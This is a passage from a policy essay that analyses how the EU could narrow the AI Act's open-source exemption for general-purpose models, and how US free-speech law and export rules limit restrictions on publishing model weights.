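Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the silence is partly due to publishers relying on the open-source exemption. They add that many of these publishers may wrongly believe they qualify, because the exemption requires a suitable licence and published information about the model. Earlier research they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in a form software can read.

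Other explanations fit the projects' silence about the Act at least as well. Most of the projects are probably not general-purpose models, and a student who uploads a program for sorting bird photographs has no Article 53 duties to be exempt from. Some publishers have never heard of the Act. Large companies may deal with compliance on their own websites or through their lawyers. Even for qualifying models, the exemption cannot fully explain the silence, because their developers must still publish a summary of the training data. But they could do so without naming the Act, and the search would have missed it.

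The study has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. They counted only English text in public repositories and took one snapshot soon after enforcement began. Whether a project mentions the Act also does not prove whether it complies. Reliance on an exemption is especially hard to detect this way, because a developer relies on one by not writing a document and has little reason to announce this on its project page.

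The study shows that few people who publish on Hugging Face have publicly tied their projects to the Act's terms. This gives a little support to the view that narrowing the exemption would disrupt few of them, but it doesn't settle whether they rely on it.

A more informative survey would cover only developers of open general-purpose models large enough to have duties under the Act, and would ask what documentation they already prepare for customers, investors or their own engineers. If most already write down their test results, few have come to rely on the exemption. Developers who had skipped testing or record-keeping because the law excused them would have more to lose if the exemption were narrowed. Surveying the same developers again a few years later would show whether reliance was growing.

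## How the EU could narrow its exemption

It is unclear how much developers rely on the EU's exemption, but the legal obstacles to narrowing it are easier to establish. The EU could narrow the exemption in four ways, listed here from easiest to hardest, and only the last needs new legislation.

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the guidelines | Commission | About three months for the 2025 version, from the start of consultation | Nobody in advance, though the Court of Justice can reject the Commission's reading |
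| Designate one model as a systemic risk | Commission | No time limit in the Act | Nobody in advance, though the developer can sue |
| Lower the compute threshold | Commission, by delegated act | Three to six months after adoption, plus drafting | Parliament or Council |
| Amend Article 53(2) | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months for the 2026 amendments, over three years for the original Act | Any of the three |

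A delegated act is a rule by which the Commission changes non-essential parts of a law, using a power the law gives it.

### Reading the exemption more strictly

The European Commission wrote the guidelines on what counts as free and open-source, and can rewrite them without a vote in Parliament or the Council. It opened its consultation on the current version on 22 April 2025 and published that version on 18 July.

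The Commission could read Recital 103 literally and treat paid technical support as monetisation. Many companies that publish weights to attract customers would then lose the exemption, whether or not their models were dangerous. Changing the rules on usage information would do more for safety. Developers must already publish their models' capabilities and limitations to qualify for the exemption, and the Commission could specify that this includes a summary of any tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers might object that legislators had excused them from documenting test results, and the Court of Justice might agree. Either way, new guidelines could only add paperwork, because developers don't have to assess and reduce a model's dangers until it is classified as a systemic risk.

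### Designating a single model

The European Commission can place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk tier. According to its *Article 51* page, it must decide that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those that define the tier. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement.

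Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria (SpringLex, *Annex XIII*, 2024). The first are the number of weights, the training data and the training compute. Later ones include test results, how autonomously the model can act and how many registered users it has. Registered users are a poor measure of an open model's reach, since people can download and share it without registering with the developer.

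Comparing the model with others is the harder problem. In the Commission's explanation, a designated model is equivalent to "the most advanced models". Most estimates put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, so an open model could be as dangerous as last year's best closed model and still fall short of this year's. The Commission may be able to get round this by relying on the word "impact". It could argue that an ability does more damage when anyone can remove the safeguards, so a slightly weaker open model has an equivalent impact. A developer could challenge that argument in court. The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes a power to update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. The Commission could strengthen its position by first using that power to add the availability of the weights to the criteria.

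### An open model that can run serious cyberattacks

Suppose a company outside the EU trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it under the Apache 2.0 licence. The company must have a copyright policy and a training summary, but it does not have to document its tests. Two months later, independent researchers show that the model can break into well-defended company networks, and the scientific panel alerts the Commission.

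The Commission can check the claim without the company's help, because its staff can download the model. If it then designates the model, the exemption ends, and the company must prepare the documentation, appoint a representative in the EU and take on the systemic-risk duties, such as adversarial testing and incident reporting.

The company could sue, but a lawsuit would not automatically suspend these duties. The company could also ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons.

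Most of this would do little about copies that people have already downloaded. Software makers might learn from the new tests which weaknesses to fix first. The company could publish a safer version, and businesses that wanted to stay on good terms with regulators would probably switch to it, but attackers would keep the old one. Someone who removed the model's refusals with a little fine-tuning would probably not count as a provider, so nobody would have to manage the risks of that copy.

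The Commission must designate each model separately. If the company trained a successor from scratch with the same compute, the successor would start out exempt. Officials would be watching the company by then, but developers do not have to notify the Commission of models below the threshold, so it might again learn of the danger only after release. Even if the Commission acted within weeks, it could be too late for the first model.

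### Withdrawal, recall and fines

The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission may also "request" a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *Article 93* page. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine.

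Article 93 does not limit withdrawal and recall to models with systemic risk, so the Commission could try to use them against an exempt model without designating it. It would have to show that the measure was "necessary and appropriate".

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall aims to take back or disable what people already have. A company can withdraw or recall a model on its own servers. The developer of an open model can withdraw it by deleting the official download page, but a recall would mean asking the people who downloaded it to delete their copies.

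The powers are even weaker against a developer with no presence in the EU. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. An exempt developer does not need an EU representative, so officials may have nobody to contact when they first learn of a danger. Designation would require the developer to appoint one, but a company willing to ignore the designation could also ignore that requirement.

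Article 93 also covers only providers, not hosting sites. Even so, a large site with customers in Europe would probably remove a model that the Commission had asked its developer to withdraw, and European businesses would be reluctant to keep building on it. That would reduce lawful use and casual misuse, but it would have much less effect on a determined attacker.

The AI Office sent its first information requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered model safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Open-weight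 developers must also publish that summary, so some of these companies may be open-weight developers, but the Commission has not named the recipients. By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced any action against a named open-weight developer.

It also has few people for the work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, in force since late July, requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the usual budget negotiations.

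### Lowering the compute threshold

A lower compute threshold would apply to models before release, whereas designation usually would not. If the Commission reduced the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer planning to train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks before releasing it, whatever the model's licence.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* gives the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state and adopts the delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. Blocking it requires a majority of all members of Parliament, currently 361 of 720, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Members who abstain or stay at home therefore help the Commission. In most lawmaking,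 inaction protects an existing exemption, but here it would let the narrowing through.

However, the change would be imprecise. By Epoch AI's estimates, the new threshold would cover Kimi K2.5, but also closed models trained with similar compute and some older models that nobody still considers dangerous. It would also go out of date quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, halving the threshold offsets less than eight months of progress. The Commission would have to keep lowering it, and each cut would require risk assessments for a larger share of harmless models.

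The Commission could also use the same power to raise the threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to update the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a model can do more with less compute. But the most advanced models keep using more compute, and companies could argue that a threshold meant to identify them should rise. If it rose to 10^26 FLOP, Kimi K3's developer would probably no longer have systemic-risk duties for that model unless the Commission designated it.

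The Commission could instead supplement compute with other benchmarks and indicators, such as a model's score on simulated network attacks. This would target the danger more directly, but somebody would have to test each model before release.

Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time. Otherwise, the power lasts until August 2029 and then renews automatically for another five years unless either objects.

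### What happened when legislators reopened the Act

The Commission can use delegated acts to update what a model's documentation must contain, but not to change who is exempt from preparing it. Changing the exemption requires an amendment to Article 53(2), which only the Commission can propose and both Parliament and the Council must approve.

The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), went through this procedure. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026), and the amendments took effect on 27 July.

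Eight months is probably close to the minimum time needed to amend the law. Legislators had a strong reason to agree on a delay to the duties on high-risk systems, because the duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and the technical standards were late. A proposal to narrow the open-source exemption would have no such deadline, and organised developers would oppose it.

The Omnibus did not change the exemption for general-purpose models or the rules on systemic risk, but it tightened the law for open releases elsewhere by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The exemption for open-source systems in Article 2(12) does not cover prohibited systems, so adding a prohibition automatically narrowed it. Since 2 December 2026, an open-source licence has no longer exempted an app designed to undress people in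 photographs.

The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if they foreseeably produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable safeguards. Legislators made some allowance for open releases. If users bypass a system's safeguards, the provider's duties depend partly on how it distributed the system, so someone who published an open image model does not have to monitor users as a website operator might. A model would probably be lawful if it had good safeguards that people could remove only by retraining it.

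The other change is to the rule that makers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with their suppliers, including developers of open general-purpose models. The new wording expressly mentions suppliers of AI models. A company without an agreement may be fined once the rules for its kind of system begin in December 2027 or August 2028.

The ban on sexual images had supporters in both the Council and Parliament. In the Council, Spain proposed a new prohibition, and Belgium supported it as long as it did not delay the legislation, according to comments the Council published. In Parliament, the right-wing Patriots for Europe group proposed banning systems that manipulate child sexual abuse material, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. As with California's SB 1000, legislators acted quickly on a harm with identifiable victims.

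It is less clear whether anyone tried to change the exemption for general-purpose models. Committee members tabled at least 450 amendments, judging by the numbering of the European Parliament's *Amendments 318*, and these may include a failed attempt. At the final vote on 16 June, members could vote on amendments to the negotiated deal only if they first passed a procedural motion, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). Two right-wing groups had tabled 14 amendments, and Parliament adopted none. It approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). There may have been no serious attempt to remove the exemption, so its survival is poor evidence that it is entrenched.

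The Act also requires the Commission to consider each year whether to change the list of banned practices, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. None of these reviews is specifically about Article 53(2). If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of 27 between August 2026 and the August 2029 deadline.

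### Legal powers and political costs

The exemption has little formal protection against change. The Commission alone can end it for a particular model, and can end it for a whole class of models unless a majority in Parliament or the Council objects. Removing it for every model would be the hardest change and would bring the least direct benefit, because it would restore only the duties to provide documentation and appoint a representative. A narrower amendment requiring developers to give regulators their test results could be worth more, since the Commission needs such evidence to know which models to designate.

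Functional entrenchment is harder to assess. The Commission has spent a year promising simpler digital rules, so it would have to explain why open developers should face more rules. A lower threshold could affect European developers as well as foreign ones, and France and Germany resisted binding rules for foundation models in 2023. American companies could ask their government for support. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Designation should be politically easier than a new threshold because it gives only one company a reason to oppose it.

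Some campaigners worry that the powers will weaken if the Commission does not use them. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted regulators to focus on the few developers with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident.

Kimi K3 could be an early test. Moonshot probably trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP, in which case it had to notify the Commission. If it did not, the Commission can still designate the model without a delegated act or an amendment. Leaving K3 alone despite good evidence of systemic risk would suggest that politics protects open models more than the law does, but the reason could also be that an evaluation unit of 36 people cannot take every case.

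## Free speech and export law as limits on narrowing

In the United States, the First Amendment and federal export rules give some protection to publishing weights, and both would remain if legislators repealed every exemption in AI law. The First Amendment forbids Congress and the states to abridge freedom of speech, and the export rules do not apply to most published software. The Commerce Department can amend the export rules by itself, but a Supreme Court ruling that weights are fully protected speech would bind every legislature in the country, and only the Court or a constitutional amendment could undo it.

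### What the courts decided about source code

No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. The closest cases are about source code, the form of a program that people write and read.

In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition, so anyone who posted it online, where foreigners could get it, needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. The district court held that source code is speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) discusses that ruling. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking),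 because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no final deadline and no real supervision by judges. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules first and the rehearing never produced a decision, so Bernstein's best-known victory is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. It added that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation passes intermediate scrutiny, and sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed.

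Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program called DeCSS that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech, but upheld an order forbidding him to post it or link to it. People could read DeCSS to learn how DVD encryption worked, but they could also run it to copy films, and Congress had legislated against that function. The case shows that a developer may gain little by establishing that code is speech.

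### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that weights differ from source code because people use code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. A programmer who reads Bernstein's code learns how his method works, but nobody learns to write sonnets by reading the billions of numbers in a language model. The comparison with a musical score is partly right, since researchers do study weights to find out how models work, but most people download weights to run them.

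Salib (2024) objects more broadly that chatbot output is not protected speech because no protected speaker is communicating. A video game conveys something its designers chose, whereas a chatbot can produce almost any statement, including many that neither its developer nor its user has thought of or endorsed. Salib accepts that the First Amendment applies less strictly when the government burdens speech by regulating the tools people use for it.

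On the other side, Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that AI outputs should be protected because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make expressive choices, as editors do, when they select training data and design guardrails. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity.

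Barthold's reasons apply less directly to weights than to outputs. A ban on publishing weights would keep people from getting a tool that produces information, but they could still use the same model through a company's app. The editorial argument is stronger, because the weights contain the developer's choices even if users can later undo them.

If courts follow the source-code cases, they will probably give weights some protection but let the government regulate what the weights do. That is a guess. *Silicon Speech* (Lensing, 2026) reports that three First Amendment experts were still debating whether and how far the Constitution protects AI speech at Vanderbilt Law School in November 2026.

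Rules that only require disclosure can also raise free-speech problems, because they compel companies to speak. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. LawAI reports that on 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law but said xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The company has appealed. If it wins, legislators may find it harder to make any developer publish documentation, whatever licence the developer uses.

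### What a licensing rule would have to satisfy

A hypothetical rule could ban publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until the Commerce Department has tested the model and issued a licence. Whether judges would uphold the rule depends on how they classify the publication of weights.

| Classification | Level of review | What the rule must satisfy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
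| Not speech | Rational basis | It has a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim | Survives |
| Speech, but the rule targets what the weights do | Intermediate | It serves an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and burdens speech no more than necessary | Could go either way |
| Speech, and the rule targets its content | Strict | It serves a compelling aim by the least restrictive means | Probably fails without strong evidence of danger |

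The intermediate test comes from the case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* recounts that the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government was punishing the destruction of the card, not the message. Commerce could similarly say that it objects to what people can do with a model, not to any ideas the weights may express.

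In later cases the Supreme Court has also required the government to show that the harm is real and that the rule will materially reduce it. A developer could therefore argue that a restriction achieves nothing when equally dangerous models are already available, which could make marginal risk a constitutional issue. But judges defer more to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of TikTok raised First Amendment concerns, and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

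The rule's wording could determine whether judges apply intermediate or strict review. A compute threshold looks content-neutral because it doesn't depend on what a model would tell people, but it covers many harmless models. A rule against publishing models that can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen is much better targeted, but a developer could call it a restriction on content because it depends on the information a model would give. A rule about models that can carry out cyberattacks is closer to the one Corley challenged unsuccessfully, because it concerns something the software does. Replacing compute thresholds with tests of dangerous capability might therefore make a law more accurate but easier to challenge, especially where the danger is biological.

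If weights are speech, a licensing rule has an extra difficulty because it is a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to block a film, to go to court promptly and prove their case there. The Court has since relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on content, such as those for events in parks, but officials still need clear standards and applicants must be able to go to court.

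Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that legislators build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them. A court could then rule that weights are speech without invalidating the whole system.

If Congress applied the film-censorship safeguards to the hypothetical rule, Commerce would have to publish its criteria, decide within a fixed period, and persuade a judge before blocking a release. The deadline would create the greatest safety problem. Film censors who missed a deadline could still stop later showings, but if officials had not finished testing a model and its developer published the weights the day after the deadline, nobody could recall them. Congress could let a court grant a short extension, which would keep a judge involved without letting a release go ahead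 just because testing was late.

### The exclusion for published material

The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restrict what people may send abroad or share with foreigners. They do not apply to unclassified software or technology that someone has made public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Posting the software or technology on a public website is enough, as SLAC's *Publicly Available* explains. An American company that has published weights under the Apache licence therefore needs no export licence when someone in Beijing downloads them. A company whose licence forbids redistribution might not qualify for this exclusion.

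This exclusion protects open developers from export controls, even though nobody wrote it for AI. But it is a regulation, and Commerce has already made exceptions to it for certain encryption software and, in 2020, for files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use to make a gun. People mostly want those files, like model weights, for what a machine can do with them. Commerce could write a similar exception for the weights of some models without going to Congress.

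Developers could challenge a narrower exclusion, but Cremean (2025) concludes that courts will uphold agency decisions on exports, and Congress has exempted export rules from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. The exclusion would be easy to narrow. Developers could still bring a First Amendment claim, however, and the outcome would depend largely on whether judges think the Constitution requires the exclusion.

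### How the encryption rule arose and why it lasted

In January 2000, the Commerce Department began letting people post encryption source code publicly without waiting for approval. Posters only had to email the government a copy or its internet address. The Ninth Circuit had been due to rehear Bernstein's case, and the government's lawyers had good reason to avoid a final defeat.

Litigation was one of several reasons the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that faced no such controls, and more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the rules. The controls also had obvious gaps. Officials told Junger that he could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence to send the same code electronically.

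The rule has outlasted five changes of president, and in 2021 Commerce dropped the email requirement for standard kinds of encryption. Fear of another lawsuit may have helped the rule last, but banks, shops and phone makers also came to depend on encryption, and programmers everywhere can write it. Restoring the controls would have hurt American companies and done little to hinder foreign spies. The rule may therefore have lasted mostly because few people wanted to change it, which is not entrenchment in the sense Levinson and Sachs use.

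Open weights resemble encryption software in that businesses build on them and other countries produce them. But a skilled programmer could write a good encryption program from a published description, while few companies can afford to train a leading model. Withholding the weights of the first model with a dangerous ability could therefore delay others by months, whereas restrictions on encryption code did little to keep it from foreigners who wanted it.

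### The diffusion rule and its exception for open models

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration introduced the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which restricted exports of chips and model weights. With some exceptions, it required a licence to export the weights of closed models to any country if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would refuse every application by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

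The diffusion rule excluded weights that developers had published. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, since guarding a model does little good if foreigners can download a better one. Each open model that surpassed the previous best could therefore have loosened the controls on closed models.

Suppose three closed models above the compute threshold score 60, 70 and 80 on whatever measure officials use, and the best open model scores 55. All three closed models need licences. If a company then publishes a model that scores 72, only the closed model that scored 80 still needs one. A Chinese company could therefore relax American export controls by publishing a model. This builds marginal-risk reasoning into law, but it can only loosen the controls, because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. California's SB 53 avoids this by not counting what other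 models already reveal.

No company ever had to comply with the diffusion rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due to begin, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The rule's text may still be in force, however. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the withdrawal as a policy of not enforcing the rule, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* likewise says that the control on weights is "currently not enforced". If so, a later administration could revive the rule without writing a new one.

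In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025).

### The June 2026 directive

Commerce's order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was a private letter to one company, with no published standard, and it controlled access to models whose weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The diffusion rule, by contrast, was public, applied to every company above a numerical threshold and controlled weights.

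Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to have a licence from then on. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. That regulation applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

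The weakest part of the order was its treatment of access as an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but not the weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked that power. Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on a model's answers. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people can also reverse-engineer a finished program's source code, and Commerce does not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

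On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Another article in Lawfare rejects the idea that denying rivals access to AI through export controls keeps the United States ahead.

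### Stopping a model before its weights are published

The same kind of letter might fit unpublished weights better than it fit Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The last hours before an American company uploads its weights would be one such point, because Commerce could send a letter at once and nobody outside the company would yet have a copy.

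The company would have a good reply under the current rules. An older official Q&A, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, says the rules do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". On that reading, uploading weights for everyone is publication, and Commerce can't require a license for it. Giving them privately to one foreign customer would still be an export. To be safe, Commerce would first have to make an exception to the exclusion for published material, as it did for gun files. It could combine this with a temporary classification for new technologies, which Mayer Brown suggests as a way to tell all developers which models concern the government.

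The free-speech objection would also be stronger than it was in June. A secret letter that forbids publication, gives no criteria and sets no deadline has nearly all the faults the Ninth Circuit panel found in Bernstein's case. A public rule with a capability threshold, a time limit and a right to go to court would be much more likely to survive a challenge, but officials would have to write it before they needed it.

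Even then, Commerce would have to know about the model in time, which is less likely while the federal government's voluntary reviews exclude open-weight models. It would also have little power over a developer like Moonshot, which publishes from China. The diffusion rule covered some closed models that foreign companies trained with American technology, so Commerce could claim similar authority over open ones, but it would have difficulty enforcing that authority in China.

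### The Berman Amendment and Chinese weights

Some American officials suggested in 2026 that they would restrict Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models*. Export rules are a poor way to stop Americans from downloading foreign weights, since a download from China is an import. The government would more likely use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions. Unlike the export rules, that act does not let the president regulate trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings. Congress added this limit in the Berman Amendment of 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format.

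No court appears to have applied the Berman Amendment to model weights. The closest attempt is a lawsuit that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5. Its complaint argues that Commerce's order exceeded both the export statute and the emergency powers act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)), and that Fable is informational material. This last argument, based on the Berman Amendment, was unlikely to succeed because Commerce had relied on the export statute. The case may have become moot when Commerce withdrew the order.

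The argument would be more useful against a ban on Chinese weights. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because the app carried informational materials. A company that wanted to keep using Kimi K3 could argue that a file of weights is also information in digital form. The government would answer that people want the file for what it does, much as Congress objected to what DeCSS did.

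Congress could remove this obstacle by writing a separate statute for foreign models. American users could still claim a First Amendment right to receive them, even though a Chinese developer working abroad has no First Amendment right of its own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Whether that ruling protects someone who downloads a model depends, again, on whether the weights count as speech.

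## Whether exemptions should be easy to narrow, and how to write them

Courts and export rules leave legislators some room to tighten the terms for open releases. The argument for settling those terms early has a fourth premise, that legislators would act too late. One way to test this premise is to compare how long a rule change takes with how long open models take to match a closed model that has crossed a dangerous capability threshold.

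### Changing a rule before open models catch up

By most estimates, the best open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. A September report by Mozilla, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, puts the gap at just over four months. The table assumes that officials need one month to test the closed model and agree that similar open models need stricter rules. It also assumes that the European Commission needs two months to draft a delegated act.

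| Change | Months until the new rule applies | If open models catch up in 4 months | If they catch up in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order under the proposed FRONTIER Act | 1 | In time | In time |
| New Commission guidelines | 4 | Barely in time | In time |
| Commission delegated act | 6 to 9 | Too late | In time unless Parliament or the Council extends its review |
| EU amendment as fast as the Digital Omnibus | 9 | Too late | Too late |
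| US statute as fast as the 2018 change to Section 230 | 16 | Too late | Too late |

New legislation comes too late even when it passes unusually quickly. Officials can make changes in time only by using powers they would already have, and new guidelines could only add paperwork. Even the White House's voluntary review framework took two months to finish, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

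As a rough example, AISI saw a jump in cyberattack skills in Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the EU had responded with an amendment as fast as the Omnibus, it would have taken effect in January 2027. By October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the open model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in cyberattack skills, or about level with those of March or April. The amendment would have come three months too late to cover GLM-5.3.

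The comparison could be too generous to legislators, because it assumes that a closed model crosses the threshold first and that someone notices. But if a rule came three months late and a leading open model appeared every two months, only one or two models would escape it. The fourth premise therefore holds for the first dangerous models, but its importance depends on how much damage they can do.

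Rules fixed early, by contrast, can become too strict. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, but published it that November. If a law had limited open release to models no more capable than GPT-2, it would now forbid almost every open language model, including ones that run on a phone.

An early rule can also measure the wrong thing. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models that answered written biology questions well gave novices no significant help with laboratory work. A law that ended the exemption for models reaching a certain score on a written virology test would have restricted those models without evidence that they made novices more dangerous. Legislators can reduce both problems by settling early who can narrow the exemption, on what evidence and how quickly,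 while leaving the exact score or compute figure open to change.

### The case for lasting protection

Slater's "durable permission" covers copies that people already have, but many businesses also need new releases. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, argues that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve. In his view, cutting off new Chinese models would destroy the American companies that host, fine-tune and build on them. A company can keep running last year's model, but it will lose customers if its competitors have better ones.

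Lambert also expects early restrictions to become entrenched. If the government reviewed open models above a capability threshold, he thinks it would raise the threshold much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, because closed models are easier to secure and their developers lobby more effectively. He adds that habits "motivated by fear" are hard to break. The encryption controls of the 1990s partly support him, since they continued after foreign competitors were already selling the same technology.

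He is less convincing when he says open models lack a powerful economic champion, because Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter twelve days after he wrote that. But small projects still have trouble following every bill. Slater notes that open-source developers won changes in California because people with technical and legal expertise took part in the debate, and that such expertise is scarce. If legislators reopened an exemption every year, developers with permanent lobbyists would have an advantage.

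Defenders of open models also see a danger in leaving control to a few companies. Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories argue that closed models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but that the companies raising them are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

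These arguments count more against bans than against tests, unless the tests cost so much that only large companies can afford them. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone upload any open model regardless of what officials decide. He describes an early critic of the FRONTIER Act who conceded that it would not kill open source but objected that a regulator could change the Act's thresholds. As introduced, the bill lets officials raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them, which largely answers that objection.

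### The case for no exemptions

In *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Tech Policy Press), David Evan Harris argues against any exemptions. Slater cites the piece as an example of people mistaking openness for a lack of safety, and points out that open developers can also test and document their models and that harm depends partly on how people deploy them.

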